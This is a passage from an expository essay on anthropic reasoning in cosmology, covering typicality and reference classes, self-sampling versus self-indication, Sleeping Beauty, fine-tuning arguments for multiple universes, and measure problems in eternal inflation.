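Repeating the experiment helps only if we know how many laboratories there are. Two results of "up" in a row would be decisive if there were ten million laboratories, but not if there were ten trillion. Since we don't know the number, we could never say that the evidence was sufficient, and building a second laboratory would make our results less conclusive. Bousso and colleagues conclude that the success of science so far is evidence for typicality.

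Hartle and Srednicki have a partial defence, because they insist on using all our data. Only laboratories whose records match ours in every other respect would count, and a universe of moderate size probably contains none. But eternal inflation predicts a universe large enough to contain an unlimited number of exact duplicates. In that universe, their rule would prevent us from rejecting any theory that gave our results a probability above zero.

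Simpson (2016) claims in *Apocalypse Now?* that we can gather evidence of typicality in a few minutes by checking whether our blood type, hair colour and country of birth are common. Most people will find that they are fairly ordinary. Someone who had lost their memory should therefore guess that they came from a populous country and, if humans had settled other planets, from a populous planet. Simpson sees no reason to change the rule if the inhabitants of those planets had evolved independently. This is a good argument for giving equal weight to people we know to exist. The Jovian example needs a further argument, because there we would use our own typicality to judge whether another population exists.

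### Barlow's correction

In *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers*, the mathematician Martin Barlow (2025) argues that, in the example of the red and blue cycles, Hartle and Srednicki's formula cannot be the probability that we exist and see red. By symmetry, the same formula would have to give the probability that we exist and see blue. On the ten-red theory, with p at 0.9, each probability would be practically 1, so they would add up to about 2. But we can't see both colours, so the sum cannot exceed 1.

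Barlow traces the mistake to a confusion between "we exist and see red" and "someone exists and sees red". If we see red, someone does, but the converse doesn't hold. We should condition on the more specific of the things we know. To do this, Barlow treats our location as an unknown, in the same way as the colours of the cycles, and assumes that we are equally likely to be in any inhabited cycle. If there are N cycles in all and M of them are red on the some-red theory, the probability of that theory after we see red is

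M / (M + N)

In the example this is 10/1,010, or about 0.01, which leaves 0.99 for the all-red theory. The result does not depend on p.

Barlow also points out that "someone sees this" is a safe substitute when no two observers could ever see the same thing. Conditioning on either statement then gives the same answer under one of the two standard rules for reasoning about many observers. Hartle and Srednicki's formula therefore gave the expected result when p was one in a million, because a second inhabited red cycle was very unlikely.

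Only one of the two standard rules favours theories that predict more observers. The rules agree about the cycles, because the two theories of the cycles predict the same number of observers on average. They disagree about Jupiter, where favouring the theory with more observers exactly cancels the penalty for making humans rare and leaves the probability of Jovians at one half. Barlow's calculation therefore supports reasoning from typicality when theories disagree about what observers see, but does not settle what to do when they disagree about how many observers there are.

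It does not fully answer Hartle and Srednicki either. Barlow sees no reason to give the inhabited cycles unequal probabilities, but Hartle and Srednicki would say there is no "we" apart from the physical systems that have our data, and so nothing that could be in one cycle rather than another. The correction shows that their formula does not give the probability of what we see. Someone who denies that there is such a probability can keep the formula, but must accept its consequences for experiments.

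### Choosing a reference class

Anyone who reasons from typicality has to say which observers we are typical of, a group philosophers call the reference class. In the Jovian example, the probability of Jovians falls from one half to 0.65 percent if the class contains all intelligent beings, but does not change if it contains only humans. It is hard to justify leaving the Jovians out if they are conscious and intelligent.

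Simpson regards the choice of class as harmless. Suppose we rank people by how far south they were born, and each of us knows only how many were born further south. Someone born in Scotland could use their rank among Scots to estimate the number of Scots, or their rank among Europeans to estimate the number of Europeans. Neither estimate is wrong, provided the person did not choose the class because of where they fall in it. But these are answers to different questions, whereas on Jupiter two classes give conflicting answers to the same question.

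Garriga and Vilenkin's solution was to include only observers with exactly the same information as ourselves in the reference class. Friederich (2018), in *Resolving the observer reference class problem in cosmology*, finds this too strict, and uses an example by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A dungeon has a hundred cells with one prisoner in each. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red, and the prisoners know this but can't see the colour of their own cell. Each prisoner should think it 90 percent likely that their cell is blue. Their different memories don't make it irrational for them to include one another in the reference class.

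### Testing typicality along with the theory

Srednicki and Hartle later proposed using evidence to choose the reference class, by testing each physical theory and an assumption about how typical we are together as a single framework. They express the assumption as a probability distribution over which observer we are, which they call a xerographic distribution, so the assumption that we are typical is one of many that can be tested.

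We can apply this to the 1,000 cycles, with p at 0.9. Pairing each of the two theories with each of two reference classes gives four frameworks, and we can start by giving them equal priors.

| Theory | Reference class | Likelihood of our seeing red | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| All red | All observers | 1 | 0.332 |
| All red | Observers who see red | 1 | 0.332 |
| Ten red | All observers | 0.01 | 0.003 |
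| Ten red | Observers who see red | 1 | 0.332 |

The evidence counts heavily against the ten-red theory combined with the class of all observers, but not against the same theory combined with the class of those who see red, because everyone in that class is certain to see red. Hartle and Srednicki's original formula is the likelihood for this narrower class, so the disagreement about the cycles can also be described as one about the reference class. The example suggests that the choice of class will often depend on the priors, even after the test.

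*Testing typicality in multiverse cosmology* (Azhar 2018) applied the method to simplified models of this kind. The paper defines typicality narrowly, as our being a random pick from all the observers who share our data. For any fixed theory, this gives the highest likelihood of the assumptions Azhar considered. We should expect this, because if any observers have our data, one picked from that group is certain to have them.

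The typicality assumption doesn't always give our data the highest likelihood when the theory can vary as well. Suppose there are three cycles and, in one theory, exactly one of them is red. Under the typicality assumption, the likelihood of our data is p. In a rival framework, the first two cycles are red, the third is blue, and we are random picks from the observers in the first two. The likelihood is then p(2 − p), which is always higher than p. At p = 0.5, for example, it is 0.75. In another rival, two of the three cycles are red and we are random picks from all observers. Its likelihood is higher than p if p is below about 0.63, and lower if p is above that value.

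Azhar concludes that we should find the best framework first and then infer from it how typical we are. But these examples are weak evidence about typicality, because the winning theories also predict more red cycles, and assuming typicality with the same theory would have done at least as well. The examples do show that assuming typicality from the start could lead us to pass over a better framework.

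Boltzmann brains give Azhar a reason to want that freedom. If most observers with our data are such brains, typicality implies that we are probably brains too, and that our next observations will be disordered. A physicist could keep the cosmological theory by assuming that we are chosen at random from the ordinary observers alone. No data we already have could count against this assumption, since both kinds of observer have the same data. Carroll says that it "seems like cheating". Ordinary observers can't tell that they are ordinary, so the assumption favours one answer only because we like it. It also rules out in advance that we could be the kind of observers Boltzmann had in mind, who live after a large fluctuation and come to understand their world quite well.

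### Friederich's objection and alternative

Friederich thinks typicality is the wrong kind of assumption to test. We can test a claim about a coin's bias because the coin has an actual bias, which we can estimate better with more tosses. But there is no true xerographic distribution to find, except in the trivial sense that each of us is certain to be the person we are.

Suppose a prisoner in the dungeon gives equal probability to being in each of the hundred cells, and then learns that their cell is blue. Under Srednicki and Hartle's method, this discovery changes only how probable the equal distribution is. That distribution still gives a 10 percent chance of being in a red cell, even though the prisoner now knows that their cell is blue. Friederich would instead update the distribution itself, so that each blue cell gets a probability of 1/90 and each red cell gets zero.

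Defenders of the method could reply that we can use the original distribution to judge the framework and the updated one to make predictions. That would remove the contradiction. But Friederich's comparison with the coin requires that there be a fact about which distribution was right to begin with, and the reply would not show that there is one.

He proposes instead that the reference class include exactly those observers we could be, given our background information. If that information gives us no reason to favour one of them over another, we should consider ourselves equally likely to be any of them. The prisoners belong in one class because no prisoner can rule out being in any of the cells. The Jovians don't belong in ours, because we know that we are human. Because they are excluded, the two theories about Jupiter remain as probable as they were before.

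We might still set aside our knowledge that we are human, to ask how much it matters. Friederich doubts that we can do this in a clear way. We would have to decide, for example, whether to keep the results from particle accelerators, since humans built them. We would also have to say how probable the Jovians would seem to someone who knew so little, and our ordinary judgements of plausibility are no guide to that.

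The red and blue cycles are much easier to handle. If we set aside the colour we saw and keep everything else, we could be in any inhabited cycle, so Friederich's rule gives the same 0.99 as Barlow's. Real cosmology falls between the two cases. If an ensemble is to explain a constant that we have already measured, we have to set aside the measurement, but Friederich knows of no single method for deciding what else to set aside. His two guidelines are that we should be able to work out which observers we could be on each theory, and to justify the priors we would give the theories if we knew only what remains. He calls the first task "a Gargantuan challenge", because it requires predicting what kinds of observers would arise under laws very different from ours.

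Friederich's rule also does not solve the problem of Boltzmann brains. If Carroll is right that nothing we know rules out our being one, then the brains that share our memories are observers we could possibly be, so they belong in the reference class.

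## Whether our existence is evidence for many universes

Some theories differ on how many universes there are, and many physicists and philosophers think that life in a finely tuned universe is strong evidence for a great many. Others think it is no evidence at all. They disagree mostly about what our evidence is.

### One universe or a thousand

Suppose each universe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing life, whatever happens in the others. One theory has a single universe and the other has 1,000. Before we take into account that life exists, the two theories seem equally plausible.

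If the evidence is that some universe has life, its probability on the single-universe theory is 0.001. On the theory that there are 1,000 universes, the probability that all of them are lifeless is 0.999^1000, or about 0.368, so the probability that at least one has life is about 0.632. The evidence therefore raises the probability that there are 1,000 universes from 50 percent to 99.8 percent.

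If the evidence is that this universe has life, the likelihood seems to be 0.001 on both theories, because the other universes have no effect on ours. In that case, we have learned nothing about how many universes there are.

We could also weight each theory by its expected number of inhabited universes, reasoning that we are more likely to exist if there are more observers. The expected number is 1 if there are 1,000 universes and 0.001 if there is only one.

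| How we treat the evidence | One universe | 1,000 universes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some universe has life | 0.001 | 0.632 | 632 |
| This universe has life | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Weight by expected inhabited universes | 0.001 | 1 | 1,000 |

### The inverse gambler's fallacy

Hacking (1987), in *The inverse gambler's fallacy*, imagines a gambler whose companion asks whether there have been many rolls of the dice that night. The gambler waits to see the next roll, which is a double six, and concludes that there have probably been many. This is a mistake, because the chance of a double six on that roll was 1 in 36 however many rolls came before it. Hacking was arguing against the physicist John Wheeler's idea of a universe that passes through many cycles, and against the inference that there were many earlier cycles because ours contains life.

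White (2000), in *Fine-tuning and multiple universes*, extended the charge to every kind of ensemble. White accepts that a larger ensemble makes it more likely that some universe has life, but argues that we may not replace specific evidence with a vaguer version of it. Suppose White feels sick and someone suggests that Adam got drunk last night. Adam's drinking would make it more likely that someone in the room feels sick, but not that White does, so White's sickness is no evidence that Adam got drunk. Likewise, we know that our own universe has life, and White holds that the existence of other universes does not make this more likely.

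John Leslie and P. J. McGrath replied to Hacking that we could not have observed a lifeless universe. In McGrath's example, Jane sleeps while an unknown number of players each roll a pair of dice once, and someone wakes her only if at least one player rolls a double six. The chance that she is woken is about 0.03 with one player and 0.64 with 36, so when she wakes, she is right to think that there were probably many players.

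White answered that Jane was bound to wake if anyone rolled a double six, whereas we were not bound to exist if any universe had life. For that to be true of us, we would have had to be something like spirits looking for a habitable universe to enter. White's version of the example has several sleepers, each with a partner who rolls once and, on a double six, wakes only that sleeper. When Jane wakes, she learns that her own partner rolled a double six, and the chance of that was 1 in 36 however many other pairs there were.

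Jane still differs from us in that she exists before anyone rolls the dice, whereas we did not exist before our universe. *Is the fine-tuning evidence for a multiverse?* (Goff 2024) removes this difference with a version in which Jane learns that she owes her existence to IVF and that the doctor fertilised the egg only after rolling a double six. She would be wrong to conclude from the double six that many other doctors had rolled dice over other eggs. She could reasonably conclude that her own doctor had rolled many times, if that was possible. But this would correspond to our universe having had many attempts at the right constants, which ensemble theories do not claim.

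### Which universe is "this universe"?

Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell (2021), in *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence*, agree that we must use our most specific evidence, but deny that the probability of "this universe has life" must be 0.001 on both theories. Suppose every universe has a number stamped on the outside, where its inhabitants can't see it. The probability that Universe One has life is 0.001 on either theory. We can call our universe Alpha. Even if Alpha is Universe One, we don't know that it is, so we can't assume that "Alpha has life" has the same probability as "Universe One has life".

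To take a more artificial name, let "Beta" refer to Universe One if that universe has life or is the only one, and otherwise to Universe Two. If there are two universes, the probability that Beta has life is the probability that at least one of them does, which is about 0.002. This holds even if Beta is Universe One, whose own chance of life was 0.001. "Alpha" is harder to assess than "Beta" because nobody has said what it would refer to if we did not exist. Isaacs and colleagues conclude only that White's figure does not follow.

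White later regretted using a name for our universe and restated the argument in the first person, asking whether other universes make it more likely that *I* would observe life. Isaacs and colleagues take up this version, which involves "self-locating evidence", or evidence about who or where one is. There are several competing theories of how to use such evidence, and the three leading ones they apply all count life in our own universe as evidence for many universes. They also prove two theorems showing that any rule for updating beliefs will give this result if it meets a few reasonable conditions. The proofs assume a simplified setting in which universes are independent of one another and being part of an ensemble doesn't make a universe more likely to have life. Within that setting, anyone who agrees with White has to reject one of the conditions.

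The theories' agreement on the direction of the evidence means less than it seems to, because they can disagree about its source. Suppose we use only the general fact that someone has the experiences we have, as Hartle and Srednicki's rule requires. Isaacs and colleagues show that almost any experience then favours many universes. They compare a single universe with an ensemble of 10^100, and give the ensemble a prior probability of one in a million. A given universe is extremely unlikely to contain a history of the Napoleonic Wars with exactly the words of the one on our shelf, but the ensemble is nearly 10^100 times as likely to contain one. Reading the book would therefore make us practically certain of the ensemble, even though this evidence has nothing to do with the constants of physics.

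Other replies to Hacking and White question their analogies. *Finetuning, many worlds, and the 'inverse gambler's fallacy'* (2005) accepts that the gambler's inference is fallacious but denies that the argument for many universes resembles it. Bradley (2009) argues in *Multiple Universes and Observation Selection Effects* that what matters is how a universe comes to be observed. If a scientist chose a universe at random and found life in it, the discovery would not be evidence about the number of universes. If she searched all of them, she would be more likely to find life the more universes there were. Our own case resembles the search in that nobody could have observed a lifeless universe, but differs in that nobody was searching.

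Other philosophers question White's assumption that our universe could have had different constants, a view Goff calls the Essentialist Response. If our universe could not have existed without its life-friendly constants, then White's 0.001 is no longer the chance of life in a universe that was going to exist anyway. The chance that our universe would exist at all becomes relevant, and that may well depend on how many universes there are. Goff argues that eternal inflation combined with string theory is best understood as implying that our universe could have had other constants, so physicists who accept that combination can't use this response. Even if Goff is right, the argument of Isaacs and colleagues still works, because they concede that our universe had only a small chance of life.

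### Self-sampling and self-indication

Bostrom (2005) states two of the assumptions used in this debate. The self-sampling assumption, which is the typicality assumption under another name, is that we should reason as if we were a random sample from our reference class. The self-indication assumption is that our existence is a reason to favour theories with many observers, other things being equal. In its exact form, we multiply the probability of each theory by the number of observers we would expect if the theory were true.

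In the example of the 1,000 universes, self-sampling alone gives a ratio of 632, since it rules out only the possibilities in which nobody exists, while self-indication gives 1,000. The difference between the two grows with the size of the ensemble. With 10,000 universes, life somewhere is almost certain, so self-sampling favours 10,000 universes over 1,000 by a factor of only 1.6, and it favours a million over 10,000 by almost nothing. Bostrom accordingly holds that an ensemble needs to be large enough to make a universe like ours probable, but that our existence gives no further support to a larger one. Under self-indication, every tenfold increase in the number of universes makes a theory ten times as probable, without limit.

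Self-sampling and self-indication also differ on whether fine-tuning matters. If every universe had a 1 in 10 chance of life, the ratio from self-sampling would fall from 632 to 10, because a single universe would then be more likely to have life. The ratio from self-indication would still be 1,000, even if life were certain in every universe. Anyone who accepts self-indication should therefore regard our existence as evidence for many universes, and should not think that the narrow range of life-friendly constants strengthens that evidence.

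### Doomsday and the presumptuous philosopher

Self-sampling leads to the doomsday argument if the reference class includes all humans who will ever live. If an urn contains either ten numbered balls or a million, we are 100,000 times as likely to draw ball number 7 if there are only ten. The doomsday argument treats people like the balls, numbered in order of birth. Bostrom puts our own number at about 60 billion and compares a total of 200 billion humans with a total of 200 trillion. If we are a random sample, our number is 1,000 times as likely with the smaller total. Someone who initially gave the smaller total a 5 percent probability should therefore raise it to about 98 percent, without learning anything about wars, diseases or asteroids.

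Bostrom gives a version that is harder to accept. A serpent tells Adam and Eve that they can sleep together without fear of pregnancy. If Eve had a child, the serpent argues, they would be the first two of billions of people, an extraordinary coincidence, so she almost certainly won't. The serpent's arithmetic is correct if Adam and Eve are random samples from all humans.

Self-indication cancels this effect exactly. It makes the larger human population 1,000 times as probable because it has 1,000 times as many people, and our early place in it then makes it 1,000 times less probable. But if we don't know our place, the preference for larger populations remains. Bostrom imagines physicists who have narrowed the possible theories of everything down to two, which seem equally plausible. One implies that the universe contains 200 billion observers, the other 200 trillion. The physicists plan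 an experiment to decide between them, but a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary because the second theory is already 1,000 times as likely.

This "presumptuous philosopher" could also dismiss the experiment's result. If the experiment gives the wrong answer one time in a hundred and favours the smaller universe, the philosopher should still consider the larger one about ten times as likely. Smeenk (2013), in *Predictability crisis in early universe cosmology*, objects that if two theories differed by a factor of 10^20 in their number of observers, almost no evidence could make us accept the one with fewer. And if any theory with a probability above zero implies infinitely many observers, self-indication makes us certain that there are infinitely many. Bostrom rejects self-indication for these reasons, and answers the serpent's argument by putting Adam and Eve, before they know whether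 Eve will conceive, in a reference class of their own.

### Sleeping Beauty

Philosophers study the same conflict in a smaller problem. Experimenters put Sleeping Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday, and that evening they give her a potion that makes her sleep and forget the day. If the coin landed tails, they wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, not knowing which day it is, what probability should she give to heads?

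"Halfers" say one half, because the coin is fair and she always knew that she would wake. "Thirders" say one third. They argue that if she learned it was Monday, she should give heads one half, since the experimenters could just as well toss the coin that evening. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she should consider Monday and Tuesday equally likely. Monday with heads, Monday with tails and Tuesday with tails are therefore equally probable. Self-sampling leads to the halfers' answer, while self-indication leads to the thirders' because there are twice as many awakenings after tails.

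Halfers say Beauty should give heads a probability of one half when she wakes. If she then learns that it is Monday, the ordinary rules of probability require her to raise this to two thirds, even if nobody has tossed the coin yet. David Lewis accepted this, but Barlow reports that almost everyone since has found it unsatisfactory. Some halfers keep the probability at one half after Beauty learns the day. Barlow shows that the ordinary rules would then require her to be certain on waking that it was Monday.

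Barlow also discusses an example by John Pittard. Experimenters secretly choose one of four people at random. They wake that person three times in the night, each time together with a different one of the others, and everyone forgets each awakening. When two people wake together, one of them must be the chosen person, and they have the same information. A thirder thinks that each of them is equally likely to be the chosen person. A halfer thinks that she has a one-quarter probability of being the chosen person and that the other has a three-quarters probability. If both are halfers, they can tell each other everything they know and still disagree.

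### Barlow's four principles

Barlow's 2025 framework turns the dispute into a mathematical one. An observer wakes in one of several cells without knowing which, and chance determines how many cells have occupants. Someone outside knows the odds and can telephone any cell. Barlow asks which probabilities the observer in the cell should use, and states four principles that seem reasonable:

- The principle of null sets: the occupant should rule out anything that has zero probability for the outsider, and should be certain of being in an occupied cell.
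- The principle of indifference: an occupant who knows exactly which cells have occupants should consider each of them equally likely to be their own.
- The principle of equivalent information: if the outsider telephones a particular cell and the occupant answers, the two have the same information and should agree about how chance turned out.
- The principal principle: until they learn which cell they are in, occupants should give every outcome the probability that the outsider would give it after learning only that someone is there.

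Barlow proves that one set of probabilities satisfies the first three principles, and that it is the only one under a mild condition that holds in all the examples Barlow has seen in the literature. It is the set that self-indication gives:

P(outcome for the occupant) = P(outcome for the outsider) × (number of occupants in that outcome) / (expected number of occupants)

According to the principal principle, multiplying each outcome's probability by its number of occupants must rule out outcomes with no occupants and change nothing else. That is possible only if all the other outcomes have the same number of occupants.

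We can check this with Sleeping Beauty. Let a be the probability of Monday with heads and b the probability of Monday with tails, which leaves 1 − a − b for Tuesday with tails. Indifference requires Monday and Tuesday to be equally likely after tails, so a + 2b = 1. Equivalent information requires a = b, and the principal principle requires a = 1/2. No values of a and b satisfy all three equations. The first two give a = b = 1/3, and the first and third give a = 1/2 and b = 1/4.

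The proof shows that everyone must give up at least one attractive principle, but not which one. Barlow gives up the principal principle, considering the halfers' difficulties more immediate than the presumptuous philosopher. Bostrom makes the opposite judgement, that the presumptuous philosopher is the worse consequence.

In a simplified ensemble that Barlow describes, the choice between the halfers' and thirders' rules hardly affects the probabilities of a constant's values if there are many universes. The universes arise at random with different values of the constant, and the average number of observers in each depends on that value. If there are likely to be very few universes, the halfers' rule gives every value about the same probability, while the thirders' rule gives more probability to values with more observers. As the number of universes grows, the halfers' answer approaches the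 thirders'. Random variations in the number of observers largely average out across many independent universes, so the total is nearly the same in every outcome.

In a large ensemble of this kind, cosmologists can therefore multiply a value's weight by its observer count without first solving the Sleeping Beauty problem. They can't use the same result to show that the ensemble exists. A theory with one universe and a theory with 1,000 predict very different numbers of observers, so the convergence doesn't apply when choosing between them.

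The two rules still nearly agree in the example of the 1,000 universes, giving the ensemble a probability of 99.8 and 99.9 percent, but only because life is so improbable in that example. If every universe were certain to have life, they would give 50 and 99.9 percent.

### Penalties for lifeless universes

Smeenk contrasts two ways of comparing an ensemble theory with a single-universe theory. Ordinary Bayesian updating uses the proportion of all universes that have the value we measure, so every lifeless universe counts against the ensemble. Anthropic reasoning uses the proportion among only the universes with observers.

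Suppose that one universe in 1,000 is habitable and that half of the habitable ones have our value of some constant. Suppose also that the single-universe theory leaves the constant to chance, with a probability of 1 in 2,000 for our value. Under ordinary updating, the ensemble theory also gives our value a probability of 1 in 2,000, so the evidence favours neither theory. Under anthropic reasoning, the ensemble theory gives our value a probability of one half, so the evidence favours it by 1,000 to one.

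Smeenk finds it unappealing that the anthropic score depends on what we count as an observer. If one universe in 100 turned out to be habitable, but no more of them had our value, the anthropic score would fall from one half to one twentieth, while the score from ordinary updating would stay the same. Smeenk sees no compelling reason to replace ordinary updating, partly because the simplest anthropic rules lead to the doomsday argument.

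The anthropic comparison also removes the lifeless universes from the ensemble but not the lifeless possibilities from the single-universe theory. If we removed the lifeless cases from both, each theory would score one half, and the existence of life would again favour neither. Treating the theories differently is reasonable only if making it unlikely that anyone exists should count against a theory.

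Carter's barn involves the same choice. If we take for granted that we would catch something, finding a mouse in a trap too small for rats is no evidence about the proportion of mice. But suppose only one animal, chosen at random, ever approaches the trap. The chance of catching anything is 0.9 if 90 percent of the animals are mice and 0.1 if 10 percent are, so a catch is evidence that the proportion of mice is high.

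Both of Barlow's rules count existence as evidence in this way. Suppose there is only one universe, and one theory gives it a 0.1 chance of containing life and another a 0.001 chance. Under either rule, an inhabitant should favour the first theory by 100 to one, although nobody could have observed an absence of life. But Barlow builds this result into the rules, which consider only outcomes in which someone exists and leave those outcomes with their original probabilities. Someone who takes our existence as given when comparing theories would reject that starting point.

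### Life and many histories

Baxter (2026), in *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?*, openly assumes that our existence counts as evidence. Baxter compares theories on which the universe has one history with theories on which many histories are equally real, as in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. If only a tiny fraction of possible histories contain life, life is unlikely if there is one history, but may be almost certain to occur somewhere if there are many. Baxter concludes that life would then be evidence for many histories.

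Baxter's evidence is that some history has life, so White can object that we know something more specific. Baxter answers that the argument is about why there is any life at all, not about where we should expect to find ourselves.

The branches of the many-worlds interpretation raise a more serious problem. They have weights that add up to 1 and serve as probabilities. Suppose that the branches with life have a total weight of one in a billion. Physicists would count an experimental result with that weight heavily against their theory, even though some branch was certain to contain it. If we treat life in the same way, its likelihood is one in a billion both with many worlds and with a single history that follows the same probabilities, so life favours neither. Baxter acknowledges that the weights govern ordinary predictions but thinks that they may not settle why there is any life, a view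 that exempts life from the rule that applies to every other observation.

The objection does not apply to 1,000 separate universes, each with its own chance of life, because adding a universe does not reduce the weight of the others. Baxter allows that ensembles of this kind could get the same support from life. These ensembles are also more relevant to fine-tuning, since the branches of a quantum state ordinarily share the same constants. Branching can therefore make up for an improbable origin of life but not for constants that forbid life.

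A defender of a single history can reply that life is common. Baxter answers that we might then expect to have seen signs of it elsewhere, although the lack of signs is better evidence against detectable civilizations than against microbes. If life is rare, we should expect to be alone whether there is one history or many. For example, if life starts independently an average of 0.01 times per history, only about 1 in 200 of the histories with any life would have a second origin. Our apparent solitude therefore does not favour either view. Baxter's argument also needs an estimate of how often life arises, and biologists have only one known example to base it on.

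## Counting observers in an infinite ensemble

In most of the examples so far, the ensemble contained a definite number of universes, so we could count the observers and divide. Eternal inflation predicts infinitely many universes and infinitely many observers. The measure problem is how to get probabilities from such an ensemble. In Quanta Magazine's *In a Multiverse, What Are the Odds?*, Alan Guth, one of the founders of inflation, gives the example of two-headed cows, which are rarer than one-headed cows in a single universe. An infinite ensemble contains infinitely many of each, and we can't get a ratio by dividing one infinity by another.

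### Shares of an infinite set

As with the primes, the share of even numbers among the whole numbers depends on the order in which we list them. It is one half in the usual order. Smeenk lists them instead as 1, 3, 5, 2, 7 and so on, and if three odd numbers come before each even one, the share is one quarter.

To get a ratio from an infinite ensemble, cosmologists choose a cutoff, a rule that picks out a finite part of the ensemble, and count the events of types A and B inside it. Then they let the cutoff grow and see what the ratio approaches:

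P(A) / P(B) = limit of N(A) / N(B) as the cutoff grows

Whole numbers have a natural order, from small to large. The obvious choice for universes is to count them in order of time, but general relativity has no single cosmic time. Clocks that travel by different routes show different times, so cosmologists have to define a time before they can use it as a cutoff, and different definitions put the same events in a different order.

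### How inflation becomes eternal

Physicists attribute inflation to a field called the inflaton. Matter thins out as space expands, but the inflaton's energy density stays almost constant, which makes space expand almost exponentially. Inflation ends when the field reaches its lowest energy and turns the excess into hot matter and radiation. The theory explains why distant parts of the sky have nearly the same temperature, why space is nearly flat, and what caused the slight unevenness that grew into galaxies.

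Smeenk describes two ways in which inflation could continue for ever. In one, the field slides slowly down a gentle energy slope while quantum fluctuations push it up or down at random. Where the fluctuations outweigh the slide, some regions move back up the slope and keep inflating. In the other, a barrier traps the field in a "false vacuum", a long-lasting state that does not have the lowest energy. The field escapes by quantum tunnelling at random places, and each escape creates a bubble that expands into the surrounding space.

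Inflation is eternal if inflating space grows faster than it decays. Suppose that in each unit of time the inflating volume doubles and then a tenth of it stops inflating. The inflating volume still grows by a factor of 1.8 each time, so after ten units it is about 357 times its original size. Any particular place has a 35 percent chance of still inflating by then and will almost certainly stop eventually, but new bubble universes keep forming in ever greater numbers. The space inside each bubble is infinite for its inhabitants, so a single bubble can contain infinitely many observers.

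In *Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox*, Guth and Vanchurin (2011) say that models of inflation that avoid this outcome are contrived. Smeenk replies that nobody has precisely stated the claim that inflation is generally eternal. Doing so would require a measure over all possible inflation models, which is another version of the same problem.

### Counting up to a proper time

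Proper time is the time that a clock shows as it travels. To use it as a cutoff, we take a finite patch of inflating space, imagine a clock at every point, and set all the clocks to zero. We count every observation made before the clocks reach some time t, and then let t grow. The result does not depend on the size or contents of the original patch, as long as some of it inflates eternally.

This cutoff strongly favours young universes. Suppose that the number of universes doubles every year, and that each has one observer when it is 10 years old and another when it is 12. Every universe eventually has both. But however late we stop counting, four times as many universes have reached age 10 as have reached age 12, so we count four times as many earlier observers as later ones. The cutoff therefore makes us four times as likely to be an earlier observer.

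In eternal inflation, the fastest-inflating state sets the growth rate. Bousso and colleagues expect its timescale in the string landscape to be about the Planck time, roughly 5 × 10^−44 seconds. They compare observers in universes 13.7 billion years old, like ours, with observers in universes 13 billion years old. If H is the expansion rate of the fastest-inflating state, the younger group is larger by a factor of about

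e^(3H × 0.7 billion years) ≈ e^(10^60)

The exponent contains a 3 because space grows in three dimensions. Older universes might contain more observers, but far too few to offset this factor. Observers one minute younger than us would outnumber us by a factor of more than e^(10^45). Cosmologists call this the youngness paradox.

Bousso and colleagues also calculated the microwave background temperature that observers should measure, since nobody observes the age of the universe directly. This temperature falls as a universe ages. They first ignored everyone who lives before their universe is 10 billion years old. Nearly all the remaining observers should measure a temperature very close to 3.3 kelvin, its value at that age, whereas we measure 2.7. Including earlier observers makes the mismatch worse, because the most common observers would then be "Boltzmann babies", which form by chance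 fluctuations in the hot, dense early universe.

Bousso and colleagues got the same factor when they calculated exactly how the bubbles expand, so these results did not come from a simplified treatment of the bubbles. They also tried several modifications of the cutoff, including one that the cosmologist Andrei Linde had proposed, and found none that agreed with observation. Their result rules out the proper-time cutoff but not eternal inflation, because we can combine the same ensemble with a different cutoff.

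### Counting by expansion

The scale-factor cutoff replaces ordinary clocks with clocks that advance by one unit whenever the space around them stretches by a factor of e (about 2.7). These clocks run faster where space expands faster, so every expanding region grows by the same factor per unit of this time, and the fastest-inflating state loses its advantage.

The cutoff still slightly favours young universes. Between the ages of 13 and 13.7 billion years, a universe like ours stretches by about 5 percent in each direction, so its volume grows by about 16 percent. The cutoff therefore favours observers at the earlier age by a factor of only about 1.16, which no measurement could detect.

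The main difficulty is that space does not expand everywhere. Matter inside galaxies has stopped expanding, and streams of matter cross there, so several clocks with different readings can arrive at the same place. Freivogel (2011), in *Making predictions in the multiverse*, objects that we would need to know the details of motion around our own galaxy just to calculate the present time. In practice, cosmologists often use the average expansion of the universe instead. This gives usable numbers but is an approximation and does not fully define a cutoff.

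### Counting what one observer could reach

Raphael Bousso's causal diamond is a way of counting that doesn't require putting the whole ensemble in order. We follow the path of one possible observer through space and time, and count only events that could both receive a signal from that path and send one back to it. A closely related rule, the causal patch, counts every event that could send a signal to the path before it ends.

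The idea comes from black hole physics. When physicists described the inside and outside of a black hole together, they seemed to find the same quantum information in two places, which quantum mechanics forbids. Many resolved the contradiction by noting that no single observer could see both copies, and concluded that we should describe only what one observer could access. If the same rule holds for eternal inflation, its infinities come from adding up regions that can never exchange signals.

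The diamond is finite if the path lasts for a finite time. Some paths enter universes with a cosmological constant of zero, where they can continue forever, and the rule has to exclude these. The result also depends on where the path starts. Paths that start in a state that usually decays into universes of type A give a different mixture from paths that start in a state that usually decays into type B. Anyone who uses this cutoff therefore also needs a theory of starting conditions.

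Freivogel reports that the two approaches are unexpectedly connected. If the path begins in the longest-lived state with a positive cosmological constant, the causal diamond gives the same probabilities as light-cone time, a cutoff that covers the whole ensemble and assigns each event a time based on how much of the future it can influence. While space is expanding, the scale-factor cutoff is likewise equivalent to counting everything within a fixed volume around a path that starts in that state. According to Freivogel, only these two proposals still agreed with observation by 2011. Both could still fail, because they tend to predict a negative cosmological constant, although ours is positive, and would predict that we are Boltzmann brains if any state in the landscape lasted long enough to produce such brains before it decayed.

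Other proposals have different problems. Jaume Garriga and Alexander Vilenkin imagine a "watcher" who travels through one universe after another and counts events, but the watcher would have to survive the collapse of universes in which everything else is destroyed.

Most cutoffs can't be tested by counting observers in very large but finite ensembles, because their results change abruptly when the ensemble becomes infinite. *Measure Problem for Eternal and Non-Eternal Inflation* (2010) compares four cutoffs as inflation changes from finite to eternal. The proper-time cutoff exponentially favours regions that inflated for longer when inflation is finite, but exponentially disfavours them when it is eternal. The scale-factor cutoff also favours longer inflation in the finite case, but gives it almost no preference in the eternal one. Only the "stationary" measure, which compares different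 processes after each has settled into steady growth, gives the same answer in both cases. The paper does not treat the jumps as refuting the other cutoffs, because those cutoffs were designed for eternal inflation.

### Whether a cutoff means that time can end

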